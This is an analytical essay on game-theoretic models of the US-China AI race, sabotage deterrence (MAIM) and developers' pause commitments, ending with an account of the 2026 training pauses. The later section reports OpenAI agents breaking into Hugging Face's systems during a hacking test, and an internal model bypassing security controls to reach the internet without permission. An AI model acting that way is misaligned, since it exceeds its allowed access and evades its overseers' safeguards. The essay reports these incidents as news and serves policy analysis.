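Some doubts about the first claim are technical. Even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, since a country can isolate its command systems from outside networks, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough for terrible retaliation. Many influential people in China also seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If their government shares that doubt, it has little reason to run risks to prevent the danger.

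China might also expect to catch up by copying American models, or fear what the United States would do in return. Data centres support the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack on them could look like the start of a larger war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack even if it had never heard of MAIM. But a government that had already prepared its attacks could act sooner and on weaker evidence, like Schelling's radar crews.

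They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because an anonymous attack still stops the project. That is true of denial, and anonymity would protect the saboteur from retaliation. But it fits badly with using small attacks as warnings, because engineers who mistake sabotage for a software fault, much as Iranian officials misread Stuxnet, don't know they have been warned.

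Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over a seemingly harmless activity, and are unsure that cyber attacks would be enough. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they consider a strike much more likely if the leading side's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very fast. Scholars still disagree widely about how likely a preventive conflict is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

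### What cheaper sabotage would change

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to improve their cyber sabotage so that they have less need of missiles. The rival would then lose less by carrying out its threat, which would make the threat more credible, but what the leader does next depends on its other options.

Suppose the leader gains 10 if its project succeeds, loses 5 if the rival stops it, and gets 0 if it holds back. An attack on an open project in a few large data centres has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project. The leader can lower that chance to 40 per cent by spreading the project over hidden and protected sites. Better cyber tools raise the chance that the rival attacks from 50 to 90 per cent.

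| What the leader does | Worth with a 50% chance of attack | Worth with a 90% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Runs an open project | 3.25 | -2.15 |
| Runs a hidden project, if hiding costs 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Runs a hidden project, if hiding costs 5 | 2.0 | -0.4 |

At first the leader runs an open project whether hiding it would cost 4 or 5. Once sabotage is cheaper, the open project is no longer worthwhile. The leader then gives up if hiding costs 5, but hides the project and continues if it costs 4. In that case the rival can no longer watch the project and will probably fail to stop it. As in the opening model, cheaper sabotage can lead to restraint or to something more dangerous.

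Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on AI projects being hard to hide. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, and protecting them would take time that competitors could use to catch up. Delaney agrees that computing power is very concentrated now, but thinks the United States might continue developing AI in hardened underground sites or by training one model across many places. Progress in either would make hiding easier.

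The loss of 5 also matters. Rehman and colleagues observe that a leader who gives up loses the project, much as it would through sabotage. If the leader lost nothing more by being stopped than by giving up, racing would be worth trying whenever it had any chance of success. This is why MIRI expects the threat to shift from denial towards punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Wasted investment is also a loss, though, and a cautious government might not risk a very expensive project when the odds are poor.

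Cheap cyber attacks could weaken the threat if they replaced something worse. A leader in the AI race that once feared missiles might tolerate occasional damage to its software, which is Schram's argument about hassling. The players in the tabletop exercises behaved similarly. The opposite problem arises if projects become very resistant to cyber attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that deterrence would then rest on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

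A rival with cheap tools may also use them on projects that break no rule. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that a country's cyber forces need little excuse to prepare attacks on foreign data centres. By Myerson's rule, the threat of sabotage does not deter a country that would be sabotaged anyway. If cheaper tools raised the chance of an attack from 50 to 90 per cent for a dangerous project and from 10 to 60 per cent for an ordinary one, the difference would fall from 40 to 30 percentage points. The leader would then have less to gain by holding back, even though the threat would be more believable.

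### Hiding and hurrying

The evidence that attacks drive programmes into hiding comes from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, from Iraqi sources, that the raid pushed Iraq from hesitant work into a determined and secret weapons programme. A threat alone might have had less effect. A secret AI project would need enormous amounts of electricity and many advanced chips, which other governments can look for.

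A leader might instead hurry, for the same reason that an attacker might strike early if it expects to lose the chance later. Suppose the leader's project needs 12 months, including three for safety tests, and it expects its rival to have new cyber weapons in ten. By skipping the tests, it could finish in nine, before the weapons are ready. This is a conjecture. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the same threat to push the leader towards safer methods, but their view is no better supported.

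*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a theoretical reason for haste. In its model of an AI race, the winner dominates so completely that the loser can never strike back, so a country cannot safely wait as it could with a survivable nuclear force. This result depends on the assumption of total dominance, and if nuclear weapons would still deter the winner, as some critics of MAIM believe, the loser has less reason to panic. Patell and Guest also note that fear of an American lead could make other governments develop AI more recklessly, so the country making the threat may hurry as well.

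How open or protected data centres should be depends on which strategy one prefers. Delaney points out that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. That person should also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening and need not resort to missiles. Someone who prefers the race should want hardened sites and a promise of severe retaliation. Weak security also helps thieves, who can steal a model through the same openings a foreign government would use and may have no interest in stability.

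### Promising not to use the advantage

A rival has less reason to sabotage the leader's AI project if it does not expect the leader to destroy it. Patell and Guest therefore propose that the United States commit not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The United States could, for example, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow. Such a commitment would be a form of Myerson's credible restraint.

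A public promise restrains the leader only if breaking it would do the leader more harm than domination would do good, and the gains from domination could be enormous. A rival might also fear that later American leaders, or the same ones with more power, would want different things. Patell and Guest think the promise could still help, because a rival is unlikely to be certain of the worst. For example, if a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival, it faces a 15 per cent chance of being destroyed. A promise that halved the last figure would lower that chance to 7.5 per cent, which may be enough to prevent an attack even if the rival is far from fully believing the promise.

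### What governments have said

Stated American policy is to win the AI race. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a hostile opinion article published by Common Dreams in September 2026, cites the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 2025 that compared the task with the Manhattan Project. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, President Trump answered, "Whoever wins AI wins." These statements conflict with the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned that an open bid for a monopoly would provoke sabotage, but none of them is an official position on MAIM. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, has urged policymakers to put the strategy into practice.

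China's position is harder to read. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, a Bloomberg Opinion column of September 2026, compares the two countries to drivers in a game of chicken and assumes China cannot ease off while it is slightly behind. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a scholar of international relations, reports that in autumn 2026 China's state security minister called American AI a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure. Delaney's forecast requires China to believe something much stronger, that American superintelligence would end its standing as a great power.

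## 2016 to 2026: models of how a rival responds when one AI developer stops

An AI developer can also try to influence its rivals by committing to stop if its models become dangerous, or to pause for as long as others do. Rivals have more reason to believe the commitment if the developer would lose little by stopping. Some may then feel safe enough to slow down, while others may see a chance to get ahead. Researchers have studied this choice with simple games in which racing, meaning neglecting safety to go faster, takes the place of the first strike. The rival's choice in these games depends largely on how dangerous the race would be for the rival itself.

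### Four kinds of commitment

A capability tripwire is an ability that obliges a developer to add safeguards or stop once tests find it in a model. A developer that stops at a tripwire does so whatever its rivals are doing, so stopping does not punish them for continuing. Reducing what the developer loses by stopping makes its commitment more believable. This may reassure a rival that was racing out of fear, or encourage one that sees an opportunity.

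A developer can instead promise to pause if others pause. Reducing what it loses by pausing should help if the rival would rather pause together than win alone, and should otherwise change little.

A developer's threat to race if a rival races is the nearest thing to retaliation, because racing in response removes much of what the rival would gain by racing alone. But racing is usually the best response to a rival that races, even without a threat. Making racing easier therefore adds little to the threat's credibility, and it gives the developer more reason to race first.

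A developer can also commit to destroying or disabling a model if someone steals or seizes it, so that taking it gains nothing. Making this easier to do should deter theft, but it doesn't affect a rival that is building its own model.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers want a prize worth 10, and each can be careful or race. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins. If there is an accident, the prize is destroyed and each developer loses 10. The chance of an accident is 5 per cent if both are careful and r if anyone races.

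Two careful developers each get 0.95 × 5 - 0.05 × 10, or 4.25. A lone racer gets 10(1 - r) - 10r, or 10 - 20r, and its careful opponent loses 10r. If both race, each gets 5 - 15r.

| What a developer and its rival do | Worth to the developer when r = 0.1 | Worth to the developer when r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| It races alone | 8 | 2 |
| It is careful while the rival races | -1 | -4 |
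| Both race | 3.5 | -1 |

Suppose one developer pauses, meaning that it is careful whatever its rival does, and the rival believes this. When r = 0.4, the rival gets 4.25 by being careful too and 2 by racing, so it is careful. When r = 0.1, it gets 8 by racing, so it races. Its best reply changes from racing to being careful as r rises past 0.2875. Racing is the best reply to racing at both values of r.

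The rival may doubt the developer's promise to pause. At r = 0.4, it matches the pause only if it thinks the developer is more than 57 per cent likely to keep its word. At r = 0.3, the threshold is 93 per cent. If the developer comes to lose less by pausing, and this raises the promise's credibility from 40 to 70 per cent, the rival stops racing at r = 0.4. At r = 0.1, the rival races however credible the promise is, and the same rise in credibility increases its expected payoff from 5.3 to 6.65.

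Even then, the pause does not cause the rival to race. At r = 0.1, the rival gains 4.5 by racing against a racer and 3.75 by racing against a careful developer. The two sides' decisions to race are strategic complements, so a pause slightly reduces the rival's incentive to race. If racing also cost 4 in extra spending, a believable pause would be enough to stop the rival from racing.

A weaker rival can react differently. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice, a 60 per cent chance when it races against a careful leader, and none when it is careful while the leader races. Racing subtracts 2 from its payoff, and r is 0.1. Against a racing leader, it would lose 2.1 by racing and only 1 by being careful, so it does not race. If the leader pauses, racing is worth 2.4 and being careful 0.45, so it races. With the other numbers unchanged, a pause causes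 the rival to race only when r is below about 22 per cent.

### How much risk makes a rival match a pause?

Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The worked game is a prisoner's dilemma at r = 0.1 but a stag hunt at r = 0.4. In a stag hunt, each side wants to match the other's choice, and both prefer to be careful together.

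*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this distinction for superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get 0. The winner of a race takes W from the loser, unless it loses control of its AI, in which case both get −D. The essay's assumptions imply that building alone is worse than a joint pause when the chance of losing control is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 50 per cent if D equals W, and 10 per cent if D is nine times W.

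The essay answers Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. Ash's figure would suit only someone who values winning more than avoiding doom. In the essay's worked game, the two matter equally, and restraint makes sense once the chance of doom exceeds 28.75 per cent, because careful developers still have a chance of winning.

The essay's result depends on how leaders compare winning with doom. One reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever, and so would accept far more risk. The author replied that government leaders mostly do not think about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might.

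RAND researchers reached a similar distinction with a different kind of risk. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries trying to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

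(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, a country that accelerates alone gains 2.4 before the shared cost. A cautious rival will exploit a pause if c is 1 and match it if c is 4.

In this model, accelerating is always the best reply to acceleration, because a second country that accelerates adds no danger beyond what the first created. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If each racer in the worked game has a separate chance r of causing an accident, two racers at r = 0.4 each lose 4.6, while a developer that stays careful against a racer loses 4. Once r is above one-third, caution is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither developer needs a promise to choose it.

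Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about restraint. They start from two assumptions used to justify a race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments care above all about survival. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, they warn that a race could bring an attack by a rival or a loss of control. They add that a race would give enormous power to the few people who commanded the AI.

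Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 9.5, that threshold would rise to 67 per cent. Katzke and Futerman do not derive their payoffs from estimates of risk, so the low threshold partly reflects their assumption that a lone racer would gain little.

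Their own example also shows how restraint could fail. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. A pause appeals to a government that fears losing control only if pausing also makes its rival less likely to build.

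Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises can achieve this between governments, because no realistic penalty for breaking one would match the stakes. They place more hope in inspections, which need not be perfect when both sides strongly prefer restraint. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. MIRI's doubts about whether a rival could detect such a project in advance apply here too.

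### Stopping when the rival may carry on

The bleakest model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, covers the last stage of a race, when each side is deciding whether to deploy its AI. Each developer compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. A disaster would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, so the prospect of one doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of working safely, and each side loses 10 in a disaster. If the follower gets none of the prize, deploying first is better than following whenever the prize is above 1.67. But a developer can expect to gain from deploying only if the prize is above 8.33. The paper calls the range between these values the suicide region, where a developer deploys even though it expects to lose. If each side loses 20 in a disaster instead of 10, the upper limit rises to 15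 and the lower one stays the same, so in this model an accident that convinced everyone of the danger would not slow the race.

This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the developer does not. The same is true in the worked game, where the developer loses 10r through accidents whatever it does once the rival is racing. If the rival would answer a pause with a pause, the risk of disaster would affect which choice is better for the developer. The paper presents acceleration as the default in a race already under way, but developers in such a race can still react to each other, and a pause commitment is meant to change what the rival does next.

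The problem is worse if each developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. With the numbers above, a developer that thinks its AI is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe will deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing. It may also ignore a sign that its own AI is dangerous, because it fears that a more careless developer will take its place.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (technical report 2013, journal article 2016), presents one of the earliest formal models of the AI race. In this model, a pause can reduce the danger even if a rival exploits it. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's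 success at 1 minus the enmity between them.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader instead binds itself to full safety, its rival will overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20 per cent.

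When enmity is 1, the leader gets nothing by letting the rival win, compared with 0.2 by racing. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, it gets about 0.45 by letting the rival win and 0.2 by racing. A developer that only slightly dislikes its rival may therefore gain from a pledge that the rival exploits. If several other teams were close behind, they might race each other and remove much of the benefit.

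The model's main weakness is that, at an enmity of 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than its rival's success, so a team that expects to lose has no reason to avoid one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit and lets a country choose between pausing and racing with a 15 per cent risk of disaster.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give each country a separate threshold for pausing. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice, and the loser gets nothing. The leader pauses even against a racing rival if a disaster is at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The rival matches the pause only if a disaster is about 3.6 times as bad. Between these values, in a situation the paper calls Subversion, the leader pauses and the rival races, which raises the rival's chance of winning from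 12 to 38 per cent. The rival would have raced even if the leader had not paused, so the pause does not cause it to race.

In this model, the leader can accept a pause because it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning. Each country also chooses only once. A real moratorium that stopped the leader's work would steadily shrink its lead, so the leader would have less reason to begin or continue it.

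Leaving the race for good has a different effect from slowing down. In the worked game, a developer that quits leaves its rival certain to win. At r = 0.1, the rival then gets 9 by being careful and 8 by racing, so it has no reason to race. The quitter loses 0.5 on average, because the careful rival could still cause an accident. At r = 0.4, quitting is better than a joint race, in which each developer loses 1. But the rival has to be sure that the quitter will not return, and the result no longer holds if a third developer is close behind.

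### Racing as retaliation

In *Strategic Preemption*, the loser of an AI race cannot strike back, so a much smaller prize justifies an attack than in a nuclear standoff. Under the paper's formula for the standoff, with the same costs as before, an attacker with a 60 per cent chance of disarming its enemy would attack for a prize above 8.33. If that chance fell to 10 per cent, the prize would have to be above 100. In the AI race, a prize of 1.67 is enough.

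A developer can still retaliate before anyone has won, by starting to race as soon as its rival does. In the worked game at r = 0.1, this reduces the rival's payoff from 8 to 3.5, which is less than the 4.25 it would get from a joint pause. The threat is believable because the developer also gets 3.5 by racing, and only -1 if it stays careful. But for the threat to deter it, the rival must be more than 83 per cent sure that the developer will notice and catch up in time.

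Making racing cheaper does not strengthen this threat as cheaper missiles might strengthen a nuclear one. If racing costs each side 5, neither will race, so there is nothing to deter. At a cost of 4, each will race only if it expects the other to, and at 3, each will race whatever it expects. Investing in speed helps a developer start a race as well as retaliate, just as some weapons suit both attack and defence. Faster detection and a quicker restart are safer investments, provided they do not make racing first more attractive.

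Abraham and colleagues studied this kind of retaliation in a version of their model with repeated decisions. Both countries develop AI cautiously until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. In each round there is some chance that one of them succeeds, which ends the game. Until then, both earn income from ordinary progress.

In the earlier example with c = 1, a country that chose only once would exploit a pause. If the choice is repeated, and each round gives a country 0.5 when both are cautious, 0.4 when both accelerate and 0.6 when it accelerates alone, the threat preserves caution as long as the chance of success in each round is below about 42 per cent. Above that, the race is too likely to end before punishment can matter. The threat is therefore weakest when both countries think they are close to winning. The model keeps the chance of success constant, so it leaves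 out the possibility that a country keeps the agreement for years and breaks it near the end.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

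Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it advances at top speed, and b the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival does. If the danger is constant once a firm passes the safe level, the firms can keep to the pace of safety research only when the rate of disaster is at least (1 - g)(a - b), the extra profit growth they would get by racing together. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the minimum is 0.5.

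When the rate of disaster is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing can last. Pacing can last because each firm expects that if it starts racing, the other will too. Above 1, a leading firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never will. The leader's AI creates the danger, so slowing down gives the leader some safe time before the rival catches up. In one example with the rate just below 1, such a slowdown reduces the leader's earnings by only about 1.5 per cent compared with racing on.

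More danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the firms can keep adjusting their speed in response to each other, so they can avoid the danger together. It makes no difference in *Strategic Preemption*, where the rival is about to deploy in any case.

Retaliation also takes longer when firms hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that can race in secret until it releases its new model. The table shows the results of their formula for the same example, with a discount rate of 3.

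| Rate of disaster | Longest delay at which pacing lasts | How much a firm's own progress could raise its profit in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 238% |

Even a short period of secrecy prevents pacing from lasting when the danger is only just high enough to make it worthwhile, but if the rate of disaster is 1 or more, pacing can last however long the secrecy continues.

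The most doubtful assumption here is that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need the newest models to study their dangers, delaying those models would slow safety research too, and the firms would gain less by waiting. The punishment may also be hard to believe, because both firms are supposed to race forever after a single violation, even though in the middle range both would do better to forgive it and start again.

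The models differ on whether openness helps. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team has more reason to take risks when it learns that it is behind or that a rival is close behind it.

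In Fudenberg and Koh's model, openness helps because a firm learns that its rival has broken away while it can still respond. *Strategic Preemption* finds that inspections calm the race while everyone can see that the rival is years from success, but that a country that sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system first. The most useful inspections would therefore show whether a developer is keeping an agreement and reveal as little as possible about how close it is to winning.

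### Destroying a stolen model

None of these models includes theft, but a small calculation shows how a commitment to shut down a stolen model could deter it. Suppose a stolen model is worth 6 to a rival and stealing it costs 3. The theft is no longer worthwhile once the rival thinks the model is more than 50 per cent likely to stop working. A developer is more likely to disable a model if doing so costs less, so a lower cost should deter theft. But a rival that expects this protection next year may try to steal the model this year.

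Seizure and theft call for different protection. If soldiers or intruders take over a data centre, the owner can erase the model before they copy it. The owner loses little by doing this if another copy is safe elsewhere, which makes the threat to erase it easier to believe. Deleting the original doesn't affect a thief who already has a copy, so the developer would have to arrange beforehand for any copy to be useless outside its own machines.

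Destroying the model can also give a hostile rival what it wants. Suppose a rival has no interest in using the model but values its loss at 4. If a fake break-in costs 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of making the developer destroy its only copy, the rival's expected net gain is 1. A sensitive trigger that deters thieves may therefore encourage sabotage, unless the developer keeps a backup.

To influence a rival that builds its own AI, a developer would have to change what winning or losing is worth. *Strategic Preemption* suggests a treaty under which the winner shares the proceeds. With the earlier numbers, guaranteeing the loser 44 per cent of the prize would remove the suicide region. Because the treaty relies on the winner's promise to share, cheaper and more reliable enforcement should make rivals less eager to race. But a winner as dominant as the one in the model could refuse to pay.

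## 2023 to 2026: AI developers' tripwires and pauses, and what rivals did

AI developers began publishing promises to stop in 2023. At first these were capability tripwires, which had little to do with rivals. By the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had made allowances for what their rivals might do, and both had delayed training new AI models. Their conduct is the closest we have to a test of the race models, but it is a poor test because companies keep most of their training plans secret.

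### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these promises in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, calls them if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model reaches the tripwire before certain safeguards are in place, the developer promises to delay release or further development until they are. Unlike a tripwire force, such a commitment holds only as long as the developer keeps its word.

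In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer of such a model could release it only where determined users reliably fail to get this advice, and would have to store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not even keep the model, so it would probably have to pause as it approached the tripwire.

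Nobody can test for this ability directly, because the test would involve making the weapon. Researchers can ask amateurs to attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, with and without the model's help, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were simple questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show that it is close. A model may also do better with different instructions or tools, or pass only because it has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore suggests that developers leave a margin by acting when tests show the ability is near.

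A wide margin causes more unnecessary pauses, and the company that would lose from them is usually the one interpreting the tests. Suppose a developer would lose 1 unit from an unnecessary pause and 4 from going ahead with a dangerous model. It should stop once it thinks the model is more than 20 per cent likely to have crossed the tripwire. If a close rival raises the loss from an unnecessary pause to 4, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. A developer that loses less by pausing can therefore tolerate a more sensitive tripwire.

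By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar in place by a summit in France in 2025. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the danger remaining after safeguards "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower. Google's framework was more flexible, because if a model reached a danger level before the safeguards were ready, Google could either stop work or "implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

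### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, patterned on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter rules at each higher level. At level 3, for example, Anthropic had to make it unlikely that criminals could steal the model, and expensive for a foreign state to steal it. The company promised to pause training or release whenever it could not meet the rules, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe.

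Anthropic soon made its commitments depend more on what rivals did. In an October 2024 policy revision, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and withdrew the general promise to pause. It now committed to delaying a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but made no commitment otherwise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

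The new condition has some support in theory. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large lead can be safe and still win, so it loses less by holding back. A promise to hold back only when far ahead is therefore easier to believe. But such leads may be rare. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

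The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit the damage, but one company's carelessness could still lead OpenAI to relax its rules. The clause is also a weak deterrent, because a rival that has just released an unsafe system loses little when OpenAI does so.

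In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in Tech Trenches, a software engineer's newsletter. The article called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

| Promise | When the company holds back | How a rival can release it from the promise |
|---|---|---|
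| Anthropic, 2023 | Its safeguards fall short of its own rules | Only by creating an extreme emergency |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A high-risk model lacks the required safeguards | By releasing a comparable system with weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The model is dangerous and Anthropic has a significant lead | By catching up |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Every rival slows down too | By carrying on |

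A company that promises to pause if all its rivals do is less likely to end up pausing as the number of rivals grows. If there are four rivals and each is 80 per cent likely to join, independently of the others, the chance that all four join is only 41 per cent. The chance is higher if rivals join because others have. A company could also require only its closest competitors to join. But a company that requires every rival to join can sound willing to stop while running little risk of having to.

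### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and added security controls.

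In September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the whole industry. One was the attack, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit outside evaluators and give them nearly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

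The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". Of these endorsements, only Altman's promise about evaluators committed a rival to do anything.

Later in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes this to an internal model that bypassed security controls and accessed the internet without permission. On 28 September OpenAI halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

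OpenAI paused because of its own accidents, without asking whether its rivals would pause too. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that a firm can gain from slowing down alone when its own AI creates the danger. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its reputation or avoid legal trouble, so the pauses do not confirm the model.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety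 work had not progressed enough by January.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began to require specially restricted computers for its most sensitive models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that Anthropic had dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

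Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security work. This gives human researchers time to study the model before it helps build its successors. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

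Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end them without breaking a promise, so in Schelling's terms it has acted with restraint but has not bound itself.

Anthropic may have already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, which it filed on 26 October. The prospectus runs to 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that the filing disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, to protect the model better against theft. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. The delay's length and the emphasis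 on security fit, although the essay also gives better alignment, meaning AI behaviour that matches human intentions, as a reason.

### How much time do these steps gain?

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland estimates that six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous AI by only two or three days. He used a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

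The figure is so small largely because engineers can keep improving their methods on smaller models. The large model starts later but benefits from those improvements. Stopping all research would set a developer back more. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week halt to all research would lose as much progress as a twelve-week halt the year before.

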